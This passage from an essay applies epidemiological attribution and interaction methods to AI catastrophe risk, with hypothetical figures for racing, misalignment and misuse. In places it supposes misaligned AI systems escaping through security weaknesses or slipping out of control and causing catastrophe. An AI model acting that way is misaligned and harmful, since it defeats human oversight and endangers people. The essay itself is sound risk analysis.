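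Redundancy between causes lowers the sum of their attributable fractions. In the extreme case, misalignment and misuse are both present in all of 100 catastrophes, and either alone would have been enough to cause each one. Removing only one of them prevents no catastrophes, so both attributable fractions are zero. Removing both prevents all 100, so the two zeros don't mean that neither danger mattered.

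A milder case arises even when two dangers are unrelated. In the earlier example, where misuse is the danger of the 2030s and misalignment is the danger of the 2040s, removing misuse lowers the total risk from 60% to 50%, and removing misalignment lowers it from 60% to 20%. The attributable fractions are 17% and 67%, which sum to 83%, even though removing both dangers would eliminate the risk.

The four-layer model shows both effects. The attributable fractions of its four failures sum to 400% for destruction, but its successes are highly redundant as causes of survival. Cappelen and colleagues compare the layers to two companies that may each send a boat to a castaway. If both boats come, the castaway leaves on the first but would have survived without it. If each of the four layers independently has a 50% chance of holding, humanity has a 93.75% chance of survival. Making one layer certain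 to fail would lower this to 87.5%, a relative reduction of 6.7%. The four reductions sum to 27%, even though humanity survives only if at least one layer holds.

Gatto and Campbell show that redundancy between pies increases as their components become more common, and increases further when two pies share a component. Suppose everyone has the exposure, which needs one partner to cause the disease, and a separate pie needs two other components. If 40% of people have each of these three components, independently of the others, 0.4³ = 6.4% of people will complete both pies. If the second pie instead consists of the exposure's partner and one other component, 0.4² = 16% will complete both. AI dangers may share components in this way. For instance, a single weakness in a company's security might let a misaligned system escape and also let criminals steal it.

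Redundancy can also be impossible to detect from the risks alone. Pearce and Greenland imagine two people and two exposures. The first person falls ill with either exposure, and the second only with both, so the exposures interact in both people. The risk is 0% with neither exposure, 50% with just one and 100% with both. But we would see the same risks if the exposures didn't interact at all, and one person fell ill only from the first exposure and the other only from the second.

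The hundred futures are ambiguous in the same way. We could replace the 10 futures that needed both misalignment and misuse, and the 10 in which either was enough, with 10 more that needed only misalignment and 10 more that needed only misuse. Removing misalignment would still prevent 55 catastrophes, removing misuse would still prevent 40, and every combination of removals would prevent the same number as before. A forecaster who knew all of these totals exactly could not tell which set of futures was right.

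### Excess and etiologic fractions

Greenland and Robins introduced the terms "etiologic case" and "excess case." In an etiologic case, the exposure helped cause the disease. An excess case would not have happened by the end of the period without the exposure. If an exposure is never protective, every excess case is etiologic, but an etiologic case is not an excess case if another cause would have produced the disease later in the period. The attributable fraction includes only excess cases, while the etiologic fraction includes all etiologic cases.

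In one of their examples, a machine gun kills a soldier ten seconds before an artillery shell explodes in his trench. The machine gun caused his death, so he is an etiologic case. But if the shell would have killed him anyway, his death is not an excess death over the course of the battle.

Another example shows why data on risks cannot settle the etiologic fraction. Suppose that 24 of the soldiers exposed to radiation in a nuclear test develop leukaemia within 20 years, and that a perfect comparison group shows that 18 would have done so without the radiation. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 25%. Greenland and Robins describe two ways in which this could have happened:

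- The radiation brings every case of leukaemia forward by five years. It played a part in all 24 cases, so the etiologic fraction is 100%. Only the six cases in the last five years would otherwise have fallen outside the period.
- The radiation causes mutations that lead to leukaemia in six soldiers and has no effect on the other 18 cases. The etiologic fraction is 25%.

A larger study could not distinguish the two mechanisms, because both predict 24 cases with the radiation and 18 without it. Only knowledge of how radiation causes leukaemia could. The outcome of a lawsuit could also depend on the mechanism. If courts award full compensation when the exposure more probably than not caused the disease, every soldier with leukaemia would win under the first mechanism. Under the second, none would win if nobody could tell which six cases the radiation had caused.

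VanderWeele's *Attributable Fractions for Sufficient Cause Interactions* (2010) reaches a similar conclusion for whole pies (sufficient causes). If the factors never prevent harm, there are exact formulas for the proportion of disease that removing a particular sufficient cause would eliminate, but only lower bounds for the proportion that it actually produced.

In the hundred futures, misalignment has an excess fraction of 55%. Its etiologic fraction depends on what happened in the 10 futures where either misalignment or misuse was enough. If misalignment played no part in any other future that didn't need it, the etiologic fraction is 55% when the attackers always struck first in those 10, 61% when the misaligned system struck first in six of them, and 65% when it always did. A table of what each catastrophe needed does not show which struck first.

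The uncertainty is greater for racing, because a race might hasten catastrophes that would have happened without it. If racing brought every catastrophe forward by two years, its etiologic fraction would be 100%, but its attributable fraction could still be 55%. The difference between the two fractions also depends on when the period ends. In Gatto and Campbell's example, a woman's genes bring her liver cancer forward from year eight to year four. *How many are affected?*, a reply to their paper, points out that the genes raise her risk over six years but not over two or twelve.

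The etiologic fraction doesn't measure how much time a cause takes away. Greenland and Robins compare Tay-Sachs disease, which kills in early childhood, with Huntington's disease, which usually lets people live well into adulthood. Both have an etiologic fraction for death close to 100% among people with the disease. When timing matters, Greenland and Robins suggest measuring it directly, for example by the average number of years of life lost. A forecaster who thinks that racing mainly hastens disaster could estimate how many years of safety ending the race would gain. This requires judging when catastrophes would happen without the race, but not which pie was complete first.

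## Additive and multiplicative interaction

All hundred futures end in catastrophe, so they can't show how much more likely a catastrophe is when a factor is present. The two-factor risk table, which also uses invented numbers, gives the risk for each combination of misalignment and racing.

| | No racing | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| **No misalignment** | 1% | 2% |
| **Misalignment** | 5% | 10% |

The 1% covers catastrophes that need neither factor, such as a terrorist attack in a world where developers take their time. Misalignment alone adds 4 percentage points, and racing alone adds 1. If these effects simply added up, the risk with both factors would be 6%. It is 10%, and the extra 4 points are the interaction contrast:

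interaction contrast = risk with both − risk with misalignment alone − risk with racing alone + risk with neither

= 10% − 5% − 2% + 1% = 4 percentage points

The answer is different if we compare ratios. Misalignment alone multiplies the risk by five, and racing alone multiplies it by two. Together they multiply it by ten, which is 5 × 2. Racing doubles the risk whether or not the systems are misaligned, so the two don't interact on the multiplicative scale.

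In a world with both factors, removing racing cuts the risk by 50%, from 10% to 5%. Removing misalignment cuts it by 80%, to 2%, and removing both cuts it by 90%, to 1%. The separate reductions add up to 130%, which is 40 points more than the 90% reduction from removing both. This 40-point difference equals the interaction contrast divided by the 10% risk.

Researchers often know only how many times higher each risk is than the risk with neither factor. They can then calculate the relative excess risk due to interaction:

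relative excess risk = (relative risk with both) − (relative risk with misalignment alone) − (relative risk with racing alone) + 1

= 10 − 5 − 2 + 1 = 4

The relative excess is the interaction contrast divided by the risk with neither factor. Both equal 4 here only because that risk is 1%. If every risk in the table were a tenth as large, the relative excess would still be 4, but the contrast would be 0.4 points. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives an example in which two factors have an interaction contrast of 2 points in both men and women. The relative excess is 1 for men and 2 for women, because women have half the risk that men have when neither factor is present. The relative excess therefore shows whether the contrast is positive or negative, but not how large it is.

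### Why the answer depends on the scale

The interaction contrast measures interaction on the additive scale, and the ratio test measures it on the multiplicative scale. In the hypothetical figures for smoking and asbestos, 35 people per 1,000 with both exposures developed lung cancer. Adding the separate effects predicts 14, and multiplying them predicts 50. The interaction is therefore positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale. VanderWeele and Knol found the same pattern in the real data from Hilt and colleagues, where the risk with both exposures was 3 percentage points higher than addition predicts but 78% of what multiplication predicts.

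A little algebra shows why the scales disagree. If two factors multiply exactly, their interaction contrast is

(risk added by one alone × risk added by the other alone) / risk with neither

In the two-factor table this is 4 × 1 / 1 = 4 points. It can be zero only if one of the factors has no effect by itself, so two factors that each raise the risk must interact on at least one of the scales. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that reporting an interaction on some scale therefore means only that both factors matter. Whether racing and misalignment interact can be answered only for a specified scale.

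Some interactions appear on both the additive and multiplicative scales. In a trial that VanderWeele and Knol describe, a breast cancer treatment worked better without tamoxifen for women under 50 with low levels of progesterone receptors, and better with it for everyone else. Competition between developers would interact with misalignment this way if it made misaligned systems more dangerous but aligned systems safer, perhaps because rivals exposed each other's faults.

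Another such case is a factor that does nothing by itself. VanderWeele and Knol cite a genetic variant that seems to raise the risk of lung cancer only in smokers. In one study, about 51% of the combined effect of smoking and the variant came from smoking alone, 48% from the interaction and 1% from the variant alone. The same calculation for the two-factor table attributes 4 of the 9 percentage points of added risk to misalignment alone, 1 to racing alone and 4 to the interaction. Racing would resemble the variant if the risk with racing alone were 1%, the same as with neither factor.

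### Which scale counts catastrophes

Ending the race halves the risk in both rows of the two-factor table, but it prevents 10 catastrophes per 1,000 futures with aligned systems and 50 per 1,000 with misaligned systems. The difference of 40 per 1,000 is the interaction contrast. A forecaster who wants to know where ending a race would prevent the most catastrophes needs the additive scale.

The group with the larger ratio can even be the one where an intervention helps fewer people. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in people with one genotype, and from 4% to 9% in people with another. The ratio is larger in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but 100 doses would cure three extra people in that group and five in the second. In the data from Hilt and colleagues, asbestos multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 6.1 in non-smokers and by 4.7 in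 smokers. But it added 0.6 percentage points to the risk for non-smokers and 3.6 for smokers, so clearing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives.

A finding of "no interaction" on the multiplicative scale can also give false reassurance. Oral contraceptives multiply the risk of a blood clot by about the same factor in women with and without a mutation called factor V Leiden. But women with the mutation start with about seven times the risk, so the pill adds about seven times as much, and the mutation therefore matters when deciding whether to take it. The two-factor table has the same structure, so someone who looked only at the ratios could miss that the case for ending a race depends on whether the systems are aligned.

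Despite this, researchers mostly report ratios. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals, of which 61% assessed interaction but only one reported it on the additive scale. They think the main reason is that standard software produces the multiplicative measure automatically.

A better argument for ratios is that they may vary less from one setting to another. Among 125 medical meta-analyses, the effect varied detectably between studies in 47% when researchers measured it as a difference in risk and in 35% when they measured it as an odds ratio. VanderWeele and Knol are unsure whether this reflects how causes work or only how easily the tests detect variation. If it is the former, a forecaster could apply "racing doubles the risk" to a new scenario more safely than "racing adds 1 percentage point", and then convert the result into a number of catastrophes.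 Stating all four risks lets readers calculate either measure.

Both measures assume that the four risks show what would happen if someone changed the factors. Suppose a trial randomly assigns housing to homeless people and finds that housing keeps more people out of hospital among those with part-time jobs. VanderWeele and Knol point out that this is a reason to offer housing to people with jobs, but doesn't show that finding jobs for the others would make housing work better for them. Having a job may only be a sign of better mental health. Similarly, misalignment might be more dangerous in futures with a race only because governments in those futures distrust each other and respond badly to emergencies, in which case ending the race would not make misalignment less dangerous.

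### Proving that some catastrophes need both factors

An excess over additivity can also show that some catastrophes would occur with both factors present but not with only one. Such an outcome implies a sufficient cause that contains both factors. VanderWeele and Robins (2006) derived tests for these outcomes in *A Theory of Sufficient Cause Interactions*.

Suppose both factors are present in 1,000 futures, so that 100 end in catastrophe. With misalignment alone, 50 of these futures would end in catastrophe, and with racing alone, 20 would. So at most 70 of the 100 catastrophes could have happened with only one of the factors, and at least 30 could not. This is true even if racing sometimes prevents a catastrophe.

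If neither factor ever prevents a catastrophe, the minimum rises to 40. The 10 futures that would be catastrophic with neither factor would then also be catastrophic with either one alone, so they are counted in both the 50 and the 20. This leaves at most 60 different futures in which one factor would have been enough. The minimum of 40 in 1,000 equals the interaction contrast.

VanderWeele and Knol express the tests as thresholds for the relative excess risk:

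- Above 0, some outcomes need both factors, provided that neither factor ever prevents the outcome.
- Above 1, some outcomes would happen with both factors but not with only one, even if the factors are sometimes protective.
- Above 2, some outcomes would happen with both factors but not with one or neither, again even if the factors are sometimes protective.

A study of diarrhoea in people infected with rotavirus, the parasite *Giardia* or both illustrates the highest threshold. Rotavirus alone multiplied the risk by 2.63, *Giardia* alone by 1.13 and both together by 10.72. The relative excess was 7.96, and its whole 95% confidence interval lay above 2. The higher thresholds are useful for AI because nobody can rule out that racing sometimes prevents a catastrophe.

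The two-factor table has a relative excess of 4, so it passes every test. For AI, however, the four risks are judgements, so the tests can only show what those judgements imply. Anyone who accepts this table must also accept that in at least 2% of futures, a catastrophe would happen if both factors were present, but not if only one or neither were.

Some cases may need both factors even when a table fails the tests. In Pearce and Greenland's example of two people, one falls ill only with both exposures, yet the interaction contrast is 100 − 50 − 50 + 0 = 0. If the factors never prevent harm, the contrast equals the proportion of cases that need both factors minus the proportion for which either is enough. For misalignment and misuse in the hundred futures, that is 10 − 10 = 0.

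The same rule limits how many catastrophes in the two-factor table can need both factors. Racing alone adds only 1 point, so there can be at most 1% of futures in which either factor alone would be enough. If neither factor is ever protective, the catastrophe therefore needs both in 4% to 5% of futures. *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* (Lee, 2017) explains that data on risks can't give an exact figure for this kind of interaction, and derives formulas for the range.

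Two factors can pass every test without affecting each other. VanderWeele and Knol describe a cancer that develops in two independent stages. One exposure doubles the chance of the first stage, and the other makes the second stage five times as likely. Suppose, similarly, that an AI catastrophe requires a dangerous system to get through safety testing and then to do enormous harm after release. If racing raises the chance of the first step from 10% to 20%, and misalignment raises the chance of the second from 10% to 50%, the result is exactly the two-factor table.

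- neither factor: 10% × 10% = 1%
- racing alone: 20% × 10% = 2%
- misalignment alone: 10% × 50% = 5%
- both: 20% × 50% = 10%

In this story, racing doesn't affect the system's aims, and misalignment doesn't affect the tests. The excess of 4 points arises because a catastrophe requires both steps, so an interaction contrast doesn't show that racing makes misalignment itself worse. An exactly multiplicative table also doesn't prove that the causes act at separate stages, since other mechanisms can produce the same risks.

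### When the risk is already high

An amplifying condition can't multiply the risk by the same factor at every level of risk. People often say things like "racing doubles the risk of catastrophe," but doubling a risk of 60% would give 120%. In *Mindel C. Sheps*, Huitfeldt (2022) raises this problem for medicine, where doctors following standard guidelines estimate a patient's risk under treatment by multiplying the patient's existing risk by the treatment's relative risk.

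One solution is to double the hazard instead, which is the rate at which catastrophe strikes in futures that have been safe so far. Doubling the hazard squares the probability of getting through a period safely, because it is like living through the original period twice. If the risk is 60%, the probability of safety is 40%, and doubling the hazard lowers it to 40% × 40% = 16%, which makes the risk 84%. Removing the amplifying condition would lower the risk from 84% to 60%, so its attributable fraction is 24/84, or 29%, rather than the 50% implied by "doubles the risk".

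If the risk is r without the amplifying condition and the condition doubles the hazard, the risk becomes 1 − (1 − r)², and the fraction of it attributable to the condition is (1 − r) / (2 − r).

| Risk without the condition | Risk with the hazard doubled | Points added | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 19% | 9 | 47% |
| 30% | 51% | 21 | 41% |
| 60% | 84% | 24 | 29% |
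| 90% | 99% | 9 | 9% |

Forecasters with a high estimate of the total risk should therefore attribute a smaller share of it to the same amplifying condition. Suppose two forecasters are sure that a race is under way and agree that it doubles the hazard, but one puts the total risk at 10% and the other at 90%. Without the race, their estimates would be 5.1% and 68.4%. The first forecaster should therefore attribute 49% of the risk to racing and the second only 24%. The second forecaster still expects ending the race to lower the risk more, by 22 percentage points instead of 5.

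The share is smaller still if the forecaster is unsure how dangerous the world is. A 60% risk without racing could be the average of two equally likely worlds, one with a 30% risk and one with a 90% risk. Doubling the hazard raises these risks to 51% and 99%, which average 75%. Racing then adds 15 percentage points, so its attributable fraction is 15/75, or 20%. In the extreme case, where catastrophe is certain in 60% of futures and impossible in the rest, the risk stays at 60% when the hazard doubles.

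Huitfeldt favours another solution, which the biostatistician Mindel Sheps proposed in 1958. For a factor that raises the risk, Sheps compared the proportions of people who escape the outcome instead of the proportions who suffer it. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021), named after Sheps's paper, argues that this survival ratio stays the same across settings under certain assumptions about the biological "switches" that turn a treatment's effect on or off.

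In the two-factor table, racing alone lowers the probability of safety from 99% to 98%, a survival ratio of 98/99. Applied to a world with a risk of 60%, this ratio raises the risk only to 60.4%, whereas doubling the hazard raises it to 84%. A constant survival ratio fits a race that adds a separate danger, causing a catastrophe in about 1 in 99 of the futures that would otherwise have been safe, while a doubled hazard fits a race that makes every existing danger twice as bad. A forecaster who knows only that racing raises a risk of 1% to 2% can't tell which kind of race it is, and so can't predict what racing would do in a more dangerous world.

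High risk also distorts the interaction contrast. Suppose the two-factor table gives the risks for a single year and that the hazards stay constant.

| Period | Neither | Racing alone | Misalignment alone | Both | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | +4 points |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 65.1% | +16.3 points |
| 50 years | 39.5% | 63.6% | 92.3% | 99.5% | −16.9 points |

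After 50 years the contrast is negative, although the factors act in the same way throughout. By then, misalignment alone makes catastrophe so likely that racing can add little. Lee (2013), in *Assessing Causal Mechanistic Interactions*, notes that over a long enough period every risk approaches 100% and the relative excess falls to zero, which hides any interaction. Lee therefore compares probabilities of survival. If misalignment and racing only added their separate hazards to the background hazard, 4.6% of futures would still be safe after 50 years. Only 0.5% are, so Lee's test still detects the interaction.

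### Multiplying many factors together

The multiplicative scale also makes it tempting to score a danger by multiplying a long list of factors, such as an AI system's capability, autonomy, access to the outside world and persistence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object that a zero for any one factor would make the whole score zero, which would be right only if every catastrophe needed every factor. A terrorist could do severe harm with a system that has almost no autonomy, and one action can have lasting consequences even if the system stops running immediately afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki would require a separate justification for multiplying the factors for each type of catastrophe.

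The illustrative model adds up the factors and their interactions and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve. This avoids both impossible scores and automatic zeros, but it makes the interactions hard to interpret. Suppose that each of two factors adds 2 to the sum and that having both adds another 0.5. If the sum starts at −4, the scores are 2% with neither factor, 12% with either one and 62% with both, an interaction contrast of +40 points. If it starts at 0, the scores are 50%, 88% and 99%, and the contrast is −27 points. The extra 0.5 is the same in both cases, but the second contrast is negative because the score has little room to rise on the flat upper part of the curve.

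### Two rare events at once

Interactions also matter less if the factors seldom occur together. In the 2020 interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Toby Ord applied this argument to "double catastrophes", in which two disasters that people could survive separately destroy humanity together. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. If milder disasters each have a 1 in 10 chance, the chance of both is still only 1 in 100, and the combination is less likely to be fatal. Ord concluded that arguments based on double catastrophes need a real correlation between the disasters. For instance, if one of the 1 in 100 disasters gave the other a 50% chance of following, the chance of both would be 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000.

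Wiblin suspected that people like stories in which several things go wrong because the details make them vivid. Ord thought he might be right, but warned that it is easy to find a bias to explain away any argument. He also said he was open to someone making a more frightening case. He added that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk consider climate change much more dangerous than he does, largely because of its effect on other risks.

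The main dispute is over how strongly disasters are correlated. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a forum post, criticises Ord's book and similar work for treating existential risks as nearly independent. *What are the odds?* (2025) makes a related objection to the four layers of protection that Cappelen and colleagues describe. If one layer fails whenever another does, a model with four layers may effectively have only two. With a 50% chance of failure for each layer, four independent layers give a risk of 6.25%, but two independent pairs give 25%. Cappelen and colleagues' conditional formula allows for this, but anyone who enters separate estimates for the four layers will get the wrong answer.

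Ord's argument applies less strongly to racing and misalignment, because neither needs to be rare. The interaction's contribution to the total risk is the interaction contrast multiplied by the probability that both factors are present. With the figures in the two-factor table, the interaction would contribute only 0.0004 percentage points if each factor had an independent 1% chance of being present, and 1 point to a total risk of 4.5% if each had an independent 50% chance. If each factor still had a 50% chance but there was a 40% chance that both were present, the interaction would contribute 1.6 points to a total of 5.1%. The factors might well occur together this often, since a developer in a hurry has less time to make its systems aligned.

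## Conditions that act through other causes

The two-factor table gives the risk for each combination of racing and misalignment, but not how likely each combination is. Racing can change these probabilities too, because it can cause misalignment as well as make it more dangerous. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race between countries would probably leave less time to learn how to align AI systems, divert resources from safety research and make it harder for rivals to cooperate on that research. A forecaster who lists racing and misalignment as separate contributions will therefore count some catastrophes twice.

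In the simplest case, racing affects the risk of catastrophe only by making misalignment more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 5% with a misaligned system and 1% with an aligned one, whether or not there is a race, and that a race raises the chance of a misaligned system from 20% to 50%. The total risk is then 80% × 1% + 20% × 5% = 1.8% without a race and 50% × 1% + 50% × 5% = 3% with one. Ending the race prevents 1.2 percentage points of risk and preventing misalignment prevents 2, but doing both still prevents only 2, because the 1.2 points are included in the 2. Adding the two figures would count the 1.2 points twice. Interaction doesn't cause this double counting, since the interaction contrast here is zero.

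The same overlap affects *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026). The experts estimated the probability that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming no new precautions, their average estimate was 16.6% for "competitive dynamics" and about 17% for misalignment. But the survey defined competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so a misaligned system released in haste belongs in both categories. Taken at face value, the two figures are consistent with a combined risk from 17% to 34%. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess the probability of at least one catastrophe and that the outcomes are probably correlated.

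*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) puts unsafe races on a tier of "hazardous social conditions", separate from the causes they act through. These conditions make it more likely that someone deploys a dangerous system, including one whose misalignment nobody has recognised. Separating them avoids counting the same risk under both a condition and its effects, but it doesn't show how much of the risk the condition accounts for.

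### Total, direct and mediated effects

The 6% example below combines the risks in the two-factor table with the same invented chances of misalignment.

| | Chance of a misaligned system | Risk if aligned | Risk if misaligned | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No racing** | 20% | 1% | 5% | 1.8% |
| **Racing** | 50% | 2% | 10% | 6% |

If a race is under way, ending it cuts the risk from 6% to 1.8%, a 70% reduction. Removing misalignment while the race continues cuts the risk to 2%, a 67% reduction. Removing both cuts the risk to 1%, an 83% reduction, although the two separate reductions add up to 137%.

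The total effect of racing is 4.2 points. It includes a mediated effect, which racing has by making misalignment (the mediator) more common, and a direct effect, which racing has in any other way.

*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* distinguishes a controlled direct effect, which fixes the mediator at the same value for everyone, from a natural direct effect, which leaves each individual's mediator as it would naturally be either with the exposure or without it. The controlled direct effect of racing is 1 point if every system is aligned and 5 points if every system is misaligned. If misalignment stays as common as it would be without a race, racing raises the risk from 1.8% to 80% × 2% + 20% × 10% = 3.6%, a natural direct effect of 1.8 points. The other 2.4 points, or 57% of the total effect, are mediated by misalignment.

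A forecaster could instead start by raising the chance of misalignment to 50% and leaving out racing's other effects. This raises the risk from 1.8% to 3%, so the mediated effect is 1.2 points, or only 29% of the total. The two answers differ by 1.2 points because in some futures racing both causes the misalignment and makes it more dangerous, and only the first method counts those futures as part of the mediated effect.

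### The four-way decomposition

VanderWeele's four-way decomposition counts those futures separately. Let q₀ be the chance of a misaligned system without a race and q₁ the chance with one.

effect of racing = (risk with racing alone − risk with neither)
+ interaction contrast × q₀
+ interaction contrast × (q₁ − q₀)
+ (risk with misalignment alone − risk with neither) × (q₁ − q₀)

The interaction contrast in the table is 4 points. Misalignment alone also happens to add 4 points, so the last two parts are equal here.

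| Part of racing's effect | Calculation | Points | How it might happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 − 1 | 1.0 | A hurried developer neglects security, and criminals steal an aligned model |
| Interaction without mediation | 4 × 20% | 0.8 | The system would have been misaligned anyway, but haste leaves its safeguards broken |
| Interaction with mediation | 4 × 30% | 1.2 | Haste causes the misalignment and also leaves the safeguards broken |
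| Mediation alone | 4 × 30% | 1.2 | Haste causes the misalignment, and working safeguards would not have stopped the system |
| **Total** | | **4.2** | |

*A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) notes that researchers often treat mediated interaction as a statistical nuisance, while the other three parts are easy to picture. For AI, mediated interaction may be one of the most important parts. The catastrophe in the opening story is an example if the race caused both the misalignment and the faulty safeguards.

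Slowing the race enough to end it would remove all four parts. Preventing misalignment would leave the direct part but remove the other three, which total 3.2 points. It would also remove the 0.8 points of risk that misalignment would pose without a race, for a total of 4 points. The two policies are almost equally good in this example, but both totals include the same 3.2 points. A larger direct part would favour slowing the race, while working on alignment would be favoured if misalignment were common even without a race.

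The parts also suggest policies that could help without ending the race or preventing all misalignment. If a law made racing developers align their systems as carefully as they would without a race, the chance of misalignment would stay at 20%, which would remove both mediated parts, or 2.4 points. Better emergency measures might instead prevent the race from making misaligned systems more dangerous, which would remove both interaction parts, or 2 points.

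### Why the assumptions are hard to defend

Researchers can estimate the four parts from data only under strong assumptions. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* explains that estimating the direct part requires that no unmeasured variable causes both the exposure and the outcome, or both the mediator and the outcome. Estimating the other three parts also requires that no unmeasured variable causes both the exposure and the mediator, and that the exposure does not affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

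Rapid technical progress could violate several of these conditions at once. It might encourage companies to race, make their systems harder to align and leave governments less time to prepare for an emergency.

The condition about causes that racing affects is even harder to meet. Suppose a race leads a company to cut its safety staff. A smaller team is more likely to produce a misaligned system and slower to respond when the system misbehaves, so the cuts are a cause of both misalignment and catastrophe. Comparing only companies with teams of the same size would leave out the effect racing has through the cuts, but ignoring team size would attribute to misalignment harm that the slow response caused.

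Forecasters who supply the numbers from their own judgement face the same problem. In the example, 50 of every 100 futures with a race have a misaligned system, and 20 of those 50 would have had one without the race. The calculation gave all 50 a risk of 10%. But a flaw that even an unhurried developer misses may be unusually dangerous. If the risk is 16% in those 20 futures and 6% in the 30 where the race caused the misalignment, the average is still 10%, the total risk is still 6%, and every number in the table of risks stays the same. But the mediated effect, which is the risk prevented by undoing the misalignment that the race caused, falls from 2.4 points to 30% × (6% − 2%) = 1.2 points.

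Forecasters also disagree about how much racing affects misalignment. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The only danger in the model is a catastrophic failure or loss of control, which Gan interprets as misalignment. Safety knowledge builds up at a steady rate, and each extra year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. In the main scenario, the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A shared rule limiting research would stretch the race to 69 months and lower the chance to 4.1%. The attributable fraction is then about 95% for racing and 100% for misalignment, since all the harm from racing comes through misalignment.

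These figures are illustrative and assume that safety research needs time more than it needs advanced AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the opposing argument, that alignment researchers need more capable systems to study, so slowing AI development would slow their work too. If that effect were strong enough, racing could even make misalignment less likely. If it lowered the chance of a misaligned system from 20% to 10%, for example, racing would raise the total risk only from 1.8% to 2.8%, and both mediated parts would be −0.4 points. Expressing each part as a percentage of racing's effect would then mean little, because some parts would offset others.

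### When alignment affects the race

The decomposition also assumes that racing influences misalignment and not the reverse. But if developers come to believe that alignment is solved, they may see less reason to avoid racing.

Suppose the chance of a race is 40%, so the total risk is 60% × 1.8% + 40% × 6% = 3.5%. A new technique halves the chance of a misaligned system, to 10% without a race and 25% with one. This lowers the risk to 1.4% without a race and 4% with one. If the chance of a race stays at 40%, the total falls to 2.4%. If confidence in the technique doubles the chance of a race to 80%, the total goes back to 3.5%. If developers are just as confident but the technique doesn't work, the total rises to 5.2%.

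*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives some theoretical support for this feedback. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Making AI less dangerous can start a race in this model, because racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can be stable, and at high levels the firms show at least some restraint.

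Faster safety research has the opposite effect in the same model. Firms that develop no faster than safety allows can then grow more quickly, which makes restraint more profitable. How an alignment breakthrough affects the race may therefore depend on whether developers take it to mean that the danger is over or that they can expect steady progress if they wait.

Developers may also pay more attention to their rivals than to the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that competitors undervalue waiting because they see coming second as a threat to their existence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people in a simulated race respond mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position, and found that falling behind led to unsafe choices. If real developers behave this way,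 news about alignment might change their speed less than news about a competitor.

A forecaster can represent feedback by dividing it into steps, so that this year's race affects next year's alignment, which affects the race the year after. But the later race is then both partly a result of the earlier one and a common cause of later misalignment and catastrophe, which violates the same condition that the cuts to safety staff violate.

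### Partitioning along a causal chain

The four-way decomposition divides only the effect of racing. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) divides the risk attributable to several factors when one leads to another. In its example, smoking during pregnancy makes low birth weight more common, and both raise a child's risk of mild intellectual disability. The method assigns smoking its total effect, including its effect through low birth weight. It assigns low birth weight only the effect it would have if smoking had not made it more common. The rest of the joint attributable fraction counts as interaction.

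Applied to the 6% example, with racing as the earlier factor, the method works as follows:

1. Removing racing prevents 4.2 of the 6 points, so racing gets 70%.
2. Resetting the chance of misalignment to 20% while the race continues gives a risk of 3.6%. Preventing misalignment would lower this to 2%, so misalignment gets 1.6/6, or 27%.
3. Removing both factors prevents 83% of the risk, so the interaction gets 83% − 70% − 27%, or about −13%.

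The interaction figure is negative because the 0.8 points of interaction without mediation are included in both racing's 4.2 points and misalignment's 1.6, and the last step subtracts them once. It doesn't mean that racing and misalignment weaken each other. For the same reason, the figure is positive when two factors together have less effect than the sum of their separate effects. In one of Mason and Tu's examples, a group with both factors has 12 cases, while adding the separate effects predicts 20, and the method gives the interaction +19%.

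The results also depend on which factor comes first. Suppose a forecaster instead assumes that misalignment comes first and does not affect whether there is a race.

| Assumed order | Racing | Misalignment | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, then misalignment | 70% | 27% | −13% | 83% |
| Misalignment, then racing | 50% | 67% | −33% | 83% |

Misalignment's share more than doubles, although none of the risks has changed. Mason and Tu acknowledge that the results depend on the assumed order, which their method cannot prove is right. They still prefer a causal order to averaging over every possible order, partly because removing one factor usually changes how common the others are.

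A forecaster can also assign racing 50% by mistake, if they remove the race but forget that misalignment would then become less common. Ferguson and O'Connell (2024), in *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*, warn that ignoring causal structure biases such calculations when one factor acts through another, as when smoking causes heart disease by raising blood pressure. They also describe a pathway-specific attributable fraction, which measures how much disease a single causal path accounts for. In the 6% example, blocking the path from racing to misalignment prevents 2.4 of the 6 points, so that path's fraction is 40%. This 40% can't be added to either factor's attributable fraction, because the same 2.4 points are already counted in the total effect of racing and in the 4 points that preventing misalignment would remove.

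## Removal in sequence and Shapley values

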